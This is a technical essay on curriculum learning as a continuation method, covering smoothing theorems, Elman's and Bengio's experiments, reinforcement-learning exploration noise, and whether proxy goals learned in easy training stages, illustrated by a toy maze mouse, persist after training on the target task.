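# Curriculum learning as a continuation method, and whether goals learned in easy stages persist

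## Curricula, smoothed objectives and learned goals

Curriculum learning means training a machine-learning system on easy versions of a task before the full one. A programmer might start a translation system on short sentences, or a game-playing program on small boards, and raise the difficulty until the system reaches the target task, the one on which its performance matters. A curriculum is the planned sequence of training data or tasks, and an easy stage is any part of it that comes before the target task. The idea comes from schools and animal training, and its results in machine learning have been mixed.

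One explanation of why curriculum learning should work comes from optimisation, where a standard way to tackle a hard problem is to solve a smoothed version first and then gradually remove the smoothing. On this account, the easy stages matter because they determine the learner's starting point for the hard training. This also raises a concern, because if early training determines where a learner ends up, a habit or goal that suited only the easy stages might persist to the end.

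### A ball on hilly ground

Training a system means adjusting its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that fix how it responds to an input. The objective is the function of those parameters that training minimises or maximises: a loss, which measures error, or an expected reward. For a loss, picture a ball on hilly ground. The ball's position stands for the current parameters, and the height of the ground there is the error. Gradient descent measures the slope under the ball and moves it a small step downhill, over and over:

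$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step depends only on the slope nearby, so the ball settles in the first hollow it rolls into, a local minimum, even if a much deeper one lies over the next ridge. A hollow's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the ball rolls into it. The picture has two dimensions, while real networks have millions and many more ways around a hill, so it is more useful for defining terms than for judging how often training gets stuck.

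A continuation method deals with the hollows by starting from an easy version of the objective and deforming it step by step into the real one while the ball follows the solution. The easy version is usually a smoothed one, in which the height at each point is replaced by the average height around it. This removes narrow valleys and peaks but keeps the broad shape. For example, ground of height $x^2 - \cos(8x)$ is a wide bowl with ripples. A ball that starts at $x = 3$ sticks almost at once, near 3.03, at a height of about 8.6, while the lowest point, at $x = 0$, has a height of −1. Averaging the height over a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks the ripples by a factor of about 3,000, which leaves a single bowl. The ball rolls to 0 and stays there as the ripples come back. Continuation methods in general are not guaranteed to find the lowest point, though. If it were in a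 deep but narrow pit at $x = 3$, the same averaging would nearly erase the pit, and the ball would still roll to 0.

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) proposed that a curriculum can serve the same purpose as smoothing the objective. The objective is an average over the training examples, so changing their weights changes its shape. A curriculum puts the weight on easy examples first, then shifts it gradually until every example has its proper weight, which produces a series of objectives ending at the real one. The paper also defines this formally, with conditions on the weights. The analogy is imperfect because smoothing always gives a blurred version of the real objective, while leaving out the hard examples gives a different objective, whose minima need not be anywhere near the good minima of the real one.

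Bengio and colleagues' second hypothesis was that a curriculum speeds up training because the learner wastes less time on examples that are noisy or still too hard for it. It matters which hypothesis is right, because an easy stage can have a lasting effect only if the training objective has more than one minimum. If there is only one, the order of training can change how soon the learner reaches it but, given enough time, not where it ends up.

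### From pigeons to neural networks

Animal trainers used the method first and called it shaping. The trainer rewards the behaviour closest to the one wanted, then gradually raises the standard. The psychologist B. F. Skinner first did this by hand in 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill, when he taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a wooden ball down a miniature alley with its beak (Peterson, 2004, *A day of great illumination*). The word "shaping" first appeared in print in 1951.

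A year later a magazine published photographs of Skinner's next well-known pupil, a Dalmatian called Agnes, who had learned within twenty minutes to run up a wall. Skinner had taped horizontal stripes to the wall so that he could judge the height of her jumps, and he rewarded her with beef for reaching higher and higher stripes. In *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Peterson suspects from the photographs that the stripes had come to guide the dog as well, so that Agnes was jumping at the highest stripe. Every rewarded jump was consistent with either goal, running up the wall or reaching the highest stripe. Testing her on a wall without stripes would have shown which one she had learned.

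The case for curricula in neural networks starts with *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993). The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network, which feeds its previous internal state back in as an extra input, to predict the next word in sentences of an artificial language. The language had verbs that agreed with their subjects and relative clauses nested inside one another. The network failed when trained on the full language from the start. It succeeded, and did well on new sentences too, when Elman split the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each, raising the share of complex sentences in equal steps from zero to 100%. It also succeeded on the full language from the start if he limited its memory, wiping the feedback every three or four words at first and less often in later phases. Elman's explanation was that the simple sentences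 let the network learn basic distinctions (noun and verb, singular and plural), which confined its later search to a small region that held the right answer.

Elman's result did not hold up well. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, trained 240 networks of the same design on six artificial languages, starting either with simple sentences or with the full language. The simple-first networks did not come out ahead in any of the languages. Rohde and Plaut then looked for a case that would favour starting small, and found one in a contrived language with no dependencies between main and embedded clauses and a corpus with no simple sentences (an error of 0.064 for simple-first training against 0.105). When they copied Elman's training settings, starting with the full language still won, but both orders did far worse than under their own settings. The original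 failure therefore likely had more to do with Elman's training settings than with the language. Some of the simple-first networks' deficit may be lack of practice, however, because only 11 of their 26 passes through the data were on the final corpus. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, reported that neither simplified input nor limited memory was necessary, and that both hindered learning as the languages became more like English.

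Bengio and colleagues took up this dispute ten years later and gave the method its present name. In their simplest experiment, a network with three hidden layers learned to sort small grey images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy stage used only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Across 20 random starts, networks that spent 128 of 256 passes on the easy shapes made the fewest errors on the full range, and a control that saw both sets mixed together from the beginning still did worse. Both groups had trained on the target images until their error stopped improving or time ran out, so the paper interprets the difference as a sign that they had stopped in different local minima. This interpretation is reasonable, but it is inferred from error rates, which are weak evidence about the loss surface between two solutions.

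### Rewards and goals

All of these networks had a right answer to copy. In reinforcement learning the system, known as an agent, acts and then receives a number, the reward, according to a rule that the designer has written. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward that the policy collects in it, usually with later rewards discounted:

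$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Training raises the expected return, so the ball now climbs instead of rolling down. A level is one particular situation in which the agent has to act, such as one maze with its own layout. A curriculum can vary the levels, and it can also vary what the designer asks the agent to reach in them, near targets before far ones; the latter is a goal curriculum.

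Suppose a mouse is rewarded for eating cheese in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner. After a hundred mazes, it runs straight there. We could describe the mouse as going to the cheese or going to the corner, and the record of rewards can't show which description is better because both fit it equally well. Here, the mouse's "goal" means whatever best accounts for its choices across many situations, including ones in which it never trained, as distinct from the reward the designer wrote. The word makes no claim about what goes on inside the mouse, or inside a program in its place.

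"Go to the corner" is a proxy goal because it leads to nearly the same behaviour as the true goal of reaching the cheese in training, but to different behaviour elsewhere. A distinguishing level is a training maze where pursuing the proxy earns a lower return than pursuing the true goal, such as one with the cheese at the bottom left. A corner-seeking mouse has high regret in that maze, meaning a large gap between the best achievable return and the return its policy gets. If the mouse meets such a maze only after training and runs directly to the empty corner, it shows goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. A mouse that wanders without finding the corner or the cheese has instead failed to learn to navigate mazes. Researchers have built mazes of this kind for simulated mice.

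A curriculum for the mouse could begin with an easy stage in which the cheese is always in the corner, which makes it quick to find, and then move to the target task, in which the cheese can be anywhere. A strategy or preference learned early persists if it still shows in behaviour after training on the target task, as it would if the mouse still favoured the corner after long training. Whether this happens must depend largely on the target task. If the cheese is outside the corner in half the mazes, every trip to an empty corner reduces the mouse's reward, so training discourages the habit. Training would hardly discourage it if the cheese were outside the corner in only one maze in ten thousand.

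Answering the question also requires a second mouse, trained only on the target task. If that mouse leans towards the corner just as much, the easy stage did not cause the lean. Only a difference between the two mice would show path dependence, where the final model depends on the order of training as well as the total data.

### Parameters, strategies and goals

Saying that a goal learned in an easy stage is "still there" can mean that the parameters have stayed in the same region, that a way of acting has survived, or that a preference has survived. One of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own test.

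For parameters, the claim is that the easy stage left them in some basin of the target objective and that later training only moved them further down it. To test this, an experimenter can save the parameters at the switch to the target task and measure the target loss along a straight line from there to the final parameters. If the loss never rises, the parameters probably stayed in one basin. A rise is harder to interpret, since a curved path may lead around the ridge. Even a clear result reveals little about behaviour. Elman pointed out that two nearby settings of the weights can produce very different outputs. Distant settings can also compute exactly the same function, as happens when a network's hidden units are shuffled along with their connections.

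A strategy is a habit of action. For example, the mouse may have learned in small mazes to follow the left-hand wall, which always worked there, while the large mazes of the target task have short cuts across the middle. One test is to put the trained mouse in a maze where the wall and the short cut both lead to the cheese, and trace its route. If it follows the wall more than a mouse trained only on large mazes, the strategy has persisted. The mouse may still have the right goal, since both routes end at the cheese.

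To test which goal a mouse has learned, the experimenter puts the cheese at the end of one arm and the bare corner at the end of another, equally far away, and counts how often the mouse chooses each. The mouse must be able to reach either one when it is the only option, or else the choice may reflect skill rather than preference. The cheese and the corner must also swap arms between trials, or a habit of turning right will look like a preference for the corner. Repeating the test at intervals during the target stage would show whether a preference for the corner holds steady or slowly fades.

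A curriculum relies on persistence, because the easy stage would be useless if training on the target task erased everything learned in it. The mouse's designer wants it to keep its running, turning and memory for dead ends, and to lose only its tendency to head for the corner. Elman gave examples of both useful and harmful persistence. The useful example was his network's early commitment to nouns and verbs, which he credited with its success. The harmful one was a tiny network learning "exclusive or", which should answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the case where both are on is held back until late in training, the network typically learns plain "or", which fits the other three cases, and then cannot adjust its weights to fit the fourth.

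Elman attributed part of this to a loss of plasticity, a network's capacity to keep learning from new data. The units in his networks had an S-shaped response curve, and as the weights grew, they drifted to the flat ends of the curve, where even a large error produces almost no change in the weights. Most large networks now use units with other response curves, so this cause matters much less. Rohde and Plaut, who doubted the benefits of starting small, suggested that early learning could have a different lasting effect. In their account, simplified sentences let a network develop inefficient representations, which it then has to rebuild when it meets harder grammar.

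## Theorems on continuation, and whether a curriculum satisfies them

The theory of continuation methods gives a more general way to ask what early training leaves behind, because it treats training as one path across a surface that slowly changes shape. Take a family of objectives $C_\lambda(\theta)$, one for each value of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, where $C_0$ is easy to minimise and $C_1$ is the objective the designer cares about. The method has three steps:

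1. Find the minimum of $C_0$.
2. Raise $\lambda$ a little and run gradient descent on the new $C_\lambda$, starting from the last solution.
3. Repeat until $\lambda$ reaches 1.

If each change in $\lambda$ is small enough, the ball stays at the bottom of its hollow, where the slope is zero. Differentiating that condition gives the speed at which the hollow moves:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\lambda} = -\left[\nabla^2 C_\lambda(\theta)\right]^{-1}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\nabla C_\lambda(\theta)$$

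Here $\nabla^2 C_\lambda$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the ground curves in each direction. The formula works while the hollow curves upward in every direction. If the hollow flattens in some direction, the matrix has no inverse, and the hollow may vanish, so that the ball rolls into a different one. So a continuous path from the first solution to the last may not exist or may not be unique, as Mobahi and Fisher point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation* (2015).

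Bengio and colleagues fitted curricula into this scheme by letting $\lambda$ control the training data. Let $P(z)$ be the target distribution over examples $z$, and let $W_\lambda(z)$ be a weight between 0 and 1 for each example. At stage $\lambda$ the learner trains on examples drawn from

$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z)$$

and every weight equals 1 at the end, so that $Q_1 = P$. The sequence is a curriculum if two things hold as $\lambda$ rises: the entropy of $Q_\lambda$, a measure of how varied the examples are, increases, and no example's weight ever falls. The simplest case is a training set that starts small and only grows. With $\ell(\theta; z)$ for the loss on one example, the objective at each stage is

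$$C_\lambda(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_\lambda}\left[\ell(\theta; z)\right]$$

This definition is permissive. It doesn't mention difficulty, so a training set that grows from the hardest examples to the easiest also satisfies it, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet defined "easy". It also doesn't require $C_0$ to be smooth or to have a single minimum, or neighbouring objectives to resemble each other. Some of their curricula had only two stages, so the objective jumps instead of changing gradually. They claimed the likeness to continuation only "at an abstract level".

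### Following the minimum between two wells

The theorems mostly concern a narrower family, in which the easy objectives are smoothed copies of the real one. Gaussian smoothing replaces the height at $x$ by an average over a bell curve centred there:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\left[f(x+\sigma u)\right]$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the amount of smoothing, and the method starts with a large $\sigma$ and shrinks it to zero. The heights change according to the heat equation from physics,

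$$\frac{\partial f_\sigma}{\partial \sigma} = \sigma\,\Delta f_\sigma$$

where $\Delta$ adds up the curvature in every direction. As $\sigma$ grows, valley bottoms rise and peaks sink, and the most sharply curved ones change fastest.

That last property can lead the method to the wrong place. Consider a line with two wells in it, one of depth 1 and width 0.2 at $x=3$, and one of depth 0.6 and width 1 at $x=-1$:

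$$f(x) = -e^{-(x-3)^2/(2\cdot 0.2^2)} - 0.6\,e^{-(x+1)^2/2}$$

The lowest point is at 3. Smoothing a well of width $s$ leaves it bell-shaped, but widens it to $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$ and multiplies its depth by $s/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. As $\sigma$ grows, the narrow well therefore becomes shallow much sooner than the broad one.

| Smoothing σ | Position of the ball | Depth of the narrow well | Depth of the broad well |
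|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.09 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.28 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 2 | −0.68 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 0.28 | −1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

At $\sigma=5$ the two wells have merged into one shallow basin with its bottom at −0.09. (With more smoothing the bottom approaches 0, the wells' centre of mass, because the broad well has three times the area of the narrow one.) As $\sigma$ shrinks, the bottom moves left and the ball follows. A second hollow opens on the right only when $\sigma$ falls below about 1.26, and by then the ball is at −0.98. The narrow well becomes the deeper of the two only when $\sigma$ falls below about 0.28, and by then a ridge separates it from the ball.

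The method ends at a height of −0.6 when −1 was available. Plain gradient descent from any start to the right of about 2.2 would have done better. This happened even though the path was continuous and the ball stayed at a local minimum throughout. Following a minimum doesn't guarantee finding the lowest one, and here the path led to the broad well because it was the larger feature under heavy smoothing.

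### Conditions that guarantee the lowest point

Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, identified a class of functions on which continuation does find the global minimum. They average over a ball of radius $\delta$ instead of a bell curve, and halve $\delta$ at each stage. They call a function "σ-nice" if it meets two conditions at every $\delta$ (the σ in the name is a minimum curvature, not an amount of smoothing):

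- **Centring.** For every minimum at radius $\delta$, the smoothed function at radius $\delta/2$ has a minimum no more than $\delta/2$ away.
- **Local strong convexity.** Within a distance of $3\delta$ from its minimum, the smoothed function curves upward in every direction at a rate of at least σ.

The proof consists mostly of adding distances. Let $\delta'$ be the new, halved radius. The previous stage ended within $\delta'/2$ of the old minimum, and by the centring condition the new minimum is at most $\delta'$ from the old one. The new stage therefore starts within $1.5\delta'$ of its minimum, well inside a bowl-shaped region of radius $3\delta'$. Gradient descent cannot get stuck there, and the argument repeats at the next stage. With high probability, the method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible loss after a number of gradient steps that grows roughly as $1/(\sigma^2\varepsilon^2)$.

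The two-well function fails the centring condition. Under the ball average, its lowest point jumps from −1 to 3 when $\delta$ falls to about 0.4. The jump is 4 units in a single halving of $\delta$, and the condition allows at most about 0.4.

This was easy to see only because the function is one-dimensional and has a formula. For a neural network, checking the conditions would mean finding the global minimum of every smoothed version of the loss, which would make the method unnecessary. Iwakiri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Single Loop Gaussian Homotopy Method for Non-convex Optimization*, also object that the class covers only a small part of non-convex functions and that membership is "difficult to check".

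Hazan and colleagues looked for this kind of structure in a small real network, which had 30 hidden units and classified handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. Ordinary training often stalled at a high loss. When they plotted the loss around a stalling point, it lay in a narrow valley. Smoothing with $\delta=7$ removed the valley and left a slope towards the best weights they had found. Their full method, which started at $\delta=7$, also reached a lower error than ordinary training. This is decent evidence that smoothing can help a network, but weak evidence that the network's loss is σ-nice, because the plots cover only two directions in a space of more than 3,000 dimensions.

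Without conditions of this kind the guarantees shrink a great deal. For general smooth functions, Iwakiri and colleagues prove only that their version of the method reaches a point where the slope is nearly zero, which plain gradient descent does at the same rate. Mobahi and Fisher took a different route and bounded how bad the endpoint can be. If $\hat{x}$ is where the path ends and $f^\dagger$ is the minimum of the simplified objective, then

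$$f(\hat{x}) \le w_1 f^\dagger + w_2\sqrt{\alpha}$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are positive numbers that don't depend on $f$, and $\alpha$ measures how much fine detail the function has. For a function built out of Gaussian bumps, a designer can calculate $\alpha$ in advance without running anything. The bound assumes that a continuous path exists, and it limits the damage rather than promising the best solution.

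Sato and Iiduka (2023), in *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions*, relaxed the convexity condition. In their version, the smoothed function near its minimum needs only to have no other point of zero slope, and to rise at least quadratically with distance. It can bend either way in between. Their example is a bowl with ripples, which in one dimension is

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \zeta\sin^2 x$$

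They report that the function is σ-nice for $\zeta$ below 0.5 and meets the weaker condition up to about 6.37. The improvement is bigger than these limits suggest, because below 0.5 the function is convex anyway (its second derivative, $1 + 2\zeta\cos 2x$, is always positive). The weaker condition still holds between about 2.3 and 6.37, where the function has local minima away from the centre.

### Smoothing that happens anyway

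Sato and Iiduka's other claim is that ordinary training already smooths the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples, so each step lands slightly off target, and the next estimate of the slope comes from wherever the step landed. On average, then, the ball follows the slope of a surface blurred by those errors. If the noise has bounded variance, the amount of blurring is

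$$\delta = \frac{\eta\,\tau}{\sqrt{b}}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\tau$ limits the typical error from a single example and $b$ is the number of examples in a batch. Designers usually shrink the step size over the course of training. On this account, any such run is a continuation method of a sort, with or without a curriculum, and a curriculum may have less left to contribute than the picture of a ball stuck in the first hollow suggests. The same formula offers an explanation for an experimental finding that large batches tend to end in sharp minima, which do worse on new data: a large $b$ means little blurring.

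I would not rely too heavily on the formula, for two reasons. Its derivation assumes that the noise has the same distribution throughout training, for which Sato and Iiduka cite only partial experimental support. Their convergence theorem also assumes that the run starts close to the minimum of the most heavily smoothed function.

### Convex envelopes and bounded functions

There are many ways to smooth an objective, and *On the Link between Gaussian Homotopy Continuation and Convex Envelopes* (Mobahi and Fisher, 2015) gives a reason to choose Gaussian smoothing. The convex envelope of a function is the highest convex surface that fits beneath it, like a string pulled tight under a curve. The envelope has the same minimum value as the function, which makes it an ideal place to start, but computing it usually takes far too much computation. Vese's nonlinear equation deforms any function into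 its envelope by diffusing only the parts that are not yet convex. Mobahi and Fisher proved that, for functions close to zero, the best linear approximation to this process is the heat equation, whose solution is Gaussian smoothing.

The approximation can lose the global minimum, though. On the interval from −5 to 5, the convex envelope of the two-well function has its lowest point at 3, the right answer. Vese's equation doesn't change convex regions, so it preserves the bottom of the narrow well, which is convex. Gaussian smoothing diffuses everything, so it starts filling the narrow well at once and leads the ball to −1.

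Starnes, Dereventsov and Webster (2024), in *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)*, proved that no amount of Gaussian smoothing makes a bounded, non-convex function convex. Smoothing a bounded function gives another bounded function, and the only bounded functions that are convex over the whole space are constants. Smoothing produces a constant only if the original function was already constant, and therefore already convex. Smoothing can make a non-convex function convex if the function rises without limit far from the origin. For example, $x^4 - 2x^2 + \cos(2\pi x)$ becomes convex when the Gaussian's standard deviation reaches about 0.6.

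This applies directly to reinforcement learning. If rewards are bounded, so is the expected discounted return, and Gaussian smoothing over the policy's parameters will never make it concave unless it already was. In practice this is less of a problem, because a single minimum is enough for the method to start. The two-well function is also bounded, yet at $\sigma=5$ it has one minimum and slopes towards it from everywhere, though very gently far away. The two-well function also meets Mobahi and Fisher's conditions for eventual convexity, which seems to contradict Starnes and colleagues. The two results are consistent if Mobahi and Fisher mean convex over a bounded region that widens as $\sigma$ grows.

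### Reweighting examples is not smoothing

None of these results is about changing the training data. Written side by side, the smoothed objective and the curriculum objective are

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\left[\ell(\theta+\sigma u;\, z)\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_\lambda}\left[\ell(\theta;\, z)\right]$$

Smoothing averages the loss on all the examples over nearby parameters, whereas a curriculum changes the mix of examples and leaves the parameters alone. There is no general reason for changing the mix to remove narrow valleys, and it can create them. Suppose the data consist of two examples, with losses $\theta^2 - \cos 8\theta$ and $\theta^2 + \cos 8\theta$. Their average is $\theta^2$, which has a single minimum at 0. A curriculum that starts with the first example alone minimizes the rippled loss from the previous section, so $\theta$ can get stuck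 far from 0 until the second example is added.

A curriculum behaves like smoothing if the hard examples cause the ripples in the loss and the loss on the easy examples has the same broad shape as the full loss. Whether these conditions hold depends on the task and does not follow from the definition of a curriculum. *Curriculum Learning: A Survey* (Soviany, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless concludes that every kind of curriculum, whether it changes the data, the model, the tasks or the performance measure, amounts to smoothing the loss early in training. It bases this on the expectation that easy data "should" give a smoother objective, but the two-example case shows that easy data need not do so.

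Some methods smooth a network's objective in roughly the theorists' sense. *Mollifying Networks* (Gulcehre, Moczulski and colleagues, 2016) starts with a network in which every layer copies its input forward, so only the last layer has anything to learn and the objective can be convex. A single noise setting controls this simplification. As training lowers the noise, the layers start to do their own computation and their responses become nonlinear, until the original network is restored. The training examples stay the same throughout. Gulcehre and colleagues report better results on several networks that are hard to train, but these results support continuation on the model and apply to curricula over data only by analogy.

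A second gap between the theory and its application matters more for the question of lasting goals. The standard setup starts from an objective with exactly one minimum, so there is no doubt about where the path begins. An easy stage often has many perfect solutions. The mouse from the previous section, trained with the cheese always in the corner, gives a case simple enough to solve. Let $x_1$ be the direction of the cheese and $x_2$ the direction of the corner, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that the mouse heads in the direction

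$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

with a loss equal to the squared difference from $x_1$. Weights of $(1, 0)$ describe a pure cheese-seeker and $(0, 1)$ a pure corner-seeker. In the easy stage $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, so the loss depends only on $w_1 + w_2$, and every pair of weights that adds up to 1 is perfect. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, which means that the difference $w_1 - w_2$ finishes the easy stage exactly where it started. The starting weights decide what kind of mouse comes out, and the easy stage contributes nothing to the choice.

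Smoothing doesn't reliably settle such ties either. Starnes and colleagues give the example of a function that falls to zero from left to right, then stays flat. Every point on the flat part is a minimum. The smoothed version keeps falling very slightly forever, so it has no minimum.

### When an early solution survives

Suppose that the easy stage has ended at parameters $\theta_0$ and training on the target objective $C_1$ begins. If the steps are small and free of noise, the loss changes over training time $t$ at the rate

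$$\frac{dC_1}{dt} = -\left\|\nabla C_1(\theta)\right\|^2$$

which is never positive. The loss falls as long as there is any slope, and it never rises. From this it follows that an early solution can survive indefinitely in two ways.

One is that $\theta_0$ is also a stationary point of $C_1$, a place where the slope is zero, so that training never moves the ball. To see when this happens, suppose that a share $p$ of the target examples are of a new kind, and the rest are like those of the easy stage. Then $C_1 = (1-p)\,C_{\text{easy}} + p\,C_{\text{new}}$. The slope of $C_{\text{easy}}$ at $\theta_0$ is zero because the easy stage finished there, which leaves

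$$\nabla C_1(\theta_0) = p\,\nabla C_{\text{new}}(\theta_0)$$

The early solution $\theta_0$ stays where it is only if the gradient of the loss on the new examples is zero there. This may be because the solution already handles those examples well, as the designer of a curriculum hopes, or because the loss is flat at $\theta_0$ even though the answers are wrong. Elman's saturated units come close to the second case, since their weights barely respond to a large error. If $\theta_0$ lies on a ridge or at a saddle point of the loss, even slight noise would dislodge the solution.

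The factor $p$ also allows an early solution to last for a long time without being stationary. Take a mouse with weights $(1-c,\ c)$, so that $c$ is its leaning towards the corner, and suppose that the directions of cheese and corner are unrelated in a share $p$ of the target mazes. Its loss is $2pc^2$, and under gradient descent the leaning decays as

$$c(t) = c(0)\,e^{-2pt}$$

The leaning therefore takes 5,000 times as long to halve when one maze in ten thousand separates the cheese from the corner as when half of them do. An experimenter who stopped early in the first case would find the leaning almost unchanged and might think it permanent.

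An early solution can also survive if a barrier separates it from better ones. Because the loss never rises, the ball can only reach points connected to $\theta_0$ by a route on which the loss stays at or below its starting value. If every route to the better solutions rises above that value, training can't reach them. This happened with the two wells, where the ball would have had to climb almost 0.6 from −1 to get over the ridge near 2.2. The early solution can still shift on its own side of the barrier, so its behaviour may change somewhat.

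Noise and finite steps in real training can carry the parameters over a low barrier, so a barrier can explain persistence only if it is high compared with those jumps. It must also block every route around it, which is a stronger requirement in a large network than the two-well picture suggests, though barriers could still be the explanation.

The mouse's leaning can't persist in either way, because the mouse's loss is bowl-shaped, with a single minimum, whenever $p$ is above zero. Enough training on the target mazes brings its weights to $(1, 0)$, whatever they were after the easy stage.

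Even a curriculum that met every condition in the theorems could still produce a mouse with the wrong goal. Hazan and colleagues guarantee that the final loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, and the other results also concern the objective on the training distribution. If one training maze in ten thousand is a separating maze, a mouse that seeks only the corner has a loss of 0.0002, which satisfies the guarantee for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If there are no separating mazes, its loss satisfies the guarantee however small $\varepsilon$ is. In new mazes where the cheese and the corner are unrelated, the same mouse has an average loss of 2, worse than the loss of 1 for a mouse that never moves.

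## Reinforcement-learning curricula over starts, goals and rewards

Unlike a supervised learner, which is given its training examples, a reinforcement-learning agent produces its own by acting. Designers usually make it act partly at random so that it can discover better actions. In *Policy Gradient Algorithms Implicitly Optimize by Continuation*, Bolland, Louppe and Ernst (2023) proved that, for a simple class of policies, this randomness also smooths the objective, so gradually reducing it during training is a continuation method. The task itself stays the same throughout, and the link to continuation is much closer than it is for most curricula.

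### Exploration noise as smoothing

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation. Suppose the action is a single number, such as how hard to press a pedal, and the policy computes it in situation $s$ as

$$\mu_\theta(s) = \phi(s)^\top\theta + b(s)$$

where $\phi(s)$ and $b(s)$ are fixed features of the situation. Mathematicians call such a policy affine: doubling a change in the parameters doubles the change in the action. Now jolt the parameters before every action with fresh bell-curve noise of covariance $\Lambda(s)$. The action becomes random too, with mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ and variance

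$$\Sigma(s) = \phi(s)^\top \Lambda(s)\,\phi(s)$$

A deterministic agent whose parameters are randomly perturbed as it acts behaves exactly like an agent with fixed parameters that adds noise of variance $\Sigma(s)$ to its actions. The second agent has a Gaussian policy, the usual kind in robotics, so the expected return of this policy equals the deterministic policy's return averaged over the perturbations. If training starts with a lot of action noise and gradually reduces it to zero, the final objective is the deterministic policy's own return.

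The averaging here perturbs the agent again at every step, whereas the Gaussian smoothing in the theorems would use one shifted copy of the parameters for a whole episode. The bounds that Mobahi and Fisher proved therefore don't automatically apply.

Bolland and colleagues illustrate the result with a simulated car in a landscape with two valleys. The car drives itself with a force equal to its distance from the bottom of the deeper valley times $\theta$, the only parameter. Without noise, the return has a second, lower peak where gradient ascent can stop. With enough noise, only one peak remains, and gradient ascent reaches the best $\theta$ from any starting value if the noise is reduced on a well-chosen schedule.

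The result is exact only for policies that are affine in their parameters, so for neural networks it is a first-order approximation. It also requires the amount of noise to shrink over time and not to depend on the parameters being trained, though it may depend on the situation. Many practical algorithms let training adjust the noise to raise the current return, so the smoothing can disappear before it helps. Bolland and colleagues argue that the noise should instead be used to avoid poor local optima.

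Designers also often add an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied actions. For a Gaussian policy, the bonus roughly sets a minimum noise level. By the same argument as before, a policy with this minimum is the smoothed version of a less noisy one, and gradually reducing the bonus to zero removes the smoothing.

None of this guarantees the best policy. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) identifies a noise level at which training finds a good deterministic policy from a manageable number of samples, but the proof assumes that the slope is not small where the return is poor. The paper leaves open whether enough noise can remove existing false peaks.

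A strategy learned with noise can also persist after the noise is reduced. Suppose an agent can reach a reward of 1 over a narrow bridge or a reward of 0.8 by a wide detour. If noise makes it fall off the bridge with probability $q$ at each of ten steps, the expected reward for crossing is $(1-q)^{10}$. At $q = 5\%$ that is 0.60, so the agent learns to take the detour. The bridge becomes the better route once $q$ falls below about 2.2%, but the agent may not switch. If its only parameter is its initial heading, and every heading between the two routes leads into the river, gradient ascent can't cross the dip in return, so the agent stays on the detour just as the ball stayed in the broad well.

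### Moving the start away from the goal

Smoothing helps with false peaks, but often the trouble in reinforcement learning is a reward that the agent never finds. Picture a corridor of ten steps with a choice of left or right at each. One choice is correct, a wrong one ends the attempt, and the only reward is 1 at the far end. An agent that chooses at random needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ tries on average to get its first reward. If $p_i$ is its probability of choosing correctly at step $i$, its expected return is

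$$J = p_1\,p_2\cdots p_{10}$$

Raising any $p_i$ raises $J$, so $J$ has no suboptimal local maxima. But at the start the slope in each direction is only 1/512, and the agent has to estimate it from tries that nearly all return zero.

If the agent instead starts one step from the end, it needs two tries on average. Once it has learned that step, the start moves back by one, so again only one choice is new. If a single success is enough to learn a step, the ten stages take about 20 tries, or about 25 if the agent also slips on 5% of the steps it already knows. A corridor of twenty steps takes 40 tries this way, compared with about a million without the curriculum. This fits Bengio and colleagues' second hypothesis, since the whole gain is saved time and the agent never had to escape a local optimum.

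How much the curriculum saves depends on what the agent carries over from one stage to the next. Suppose the last five steps all need "right" and the sixth from the end needs "left". An agent that stored each step separately wouldn't be affected by the earlier stages. But a neural network applies what it has learned to similar situations, so after five stages it will probably go right at the sixth step too. If it now tries "left" only 5% of the time, that step takes about 20 tries instead of 2, and the total rises from 20 tries to 38. If it tries "left" only 0.1% of the time, the step takes about 1,000 tries, and the curriculum saves almost nothing.

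This habit delays the agent but doesn't persist, because going right at the sixth step earns no reward. It would last longer if "right" also led to the reward by a longer route. With a discount of 0.99 and four extra steps, the longer route gives 96% as much discounted reward as the direct one. If a single logistic parameter sets the probability of going left, the slope towards "left" is then about 25 times smaller than when "right" earns nothing.

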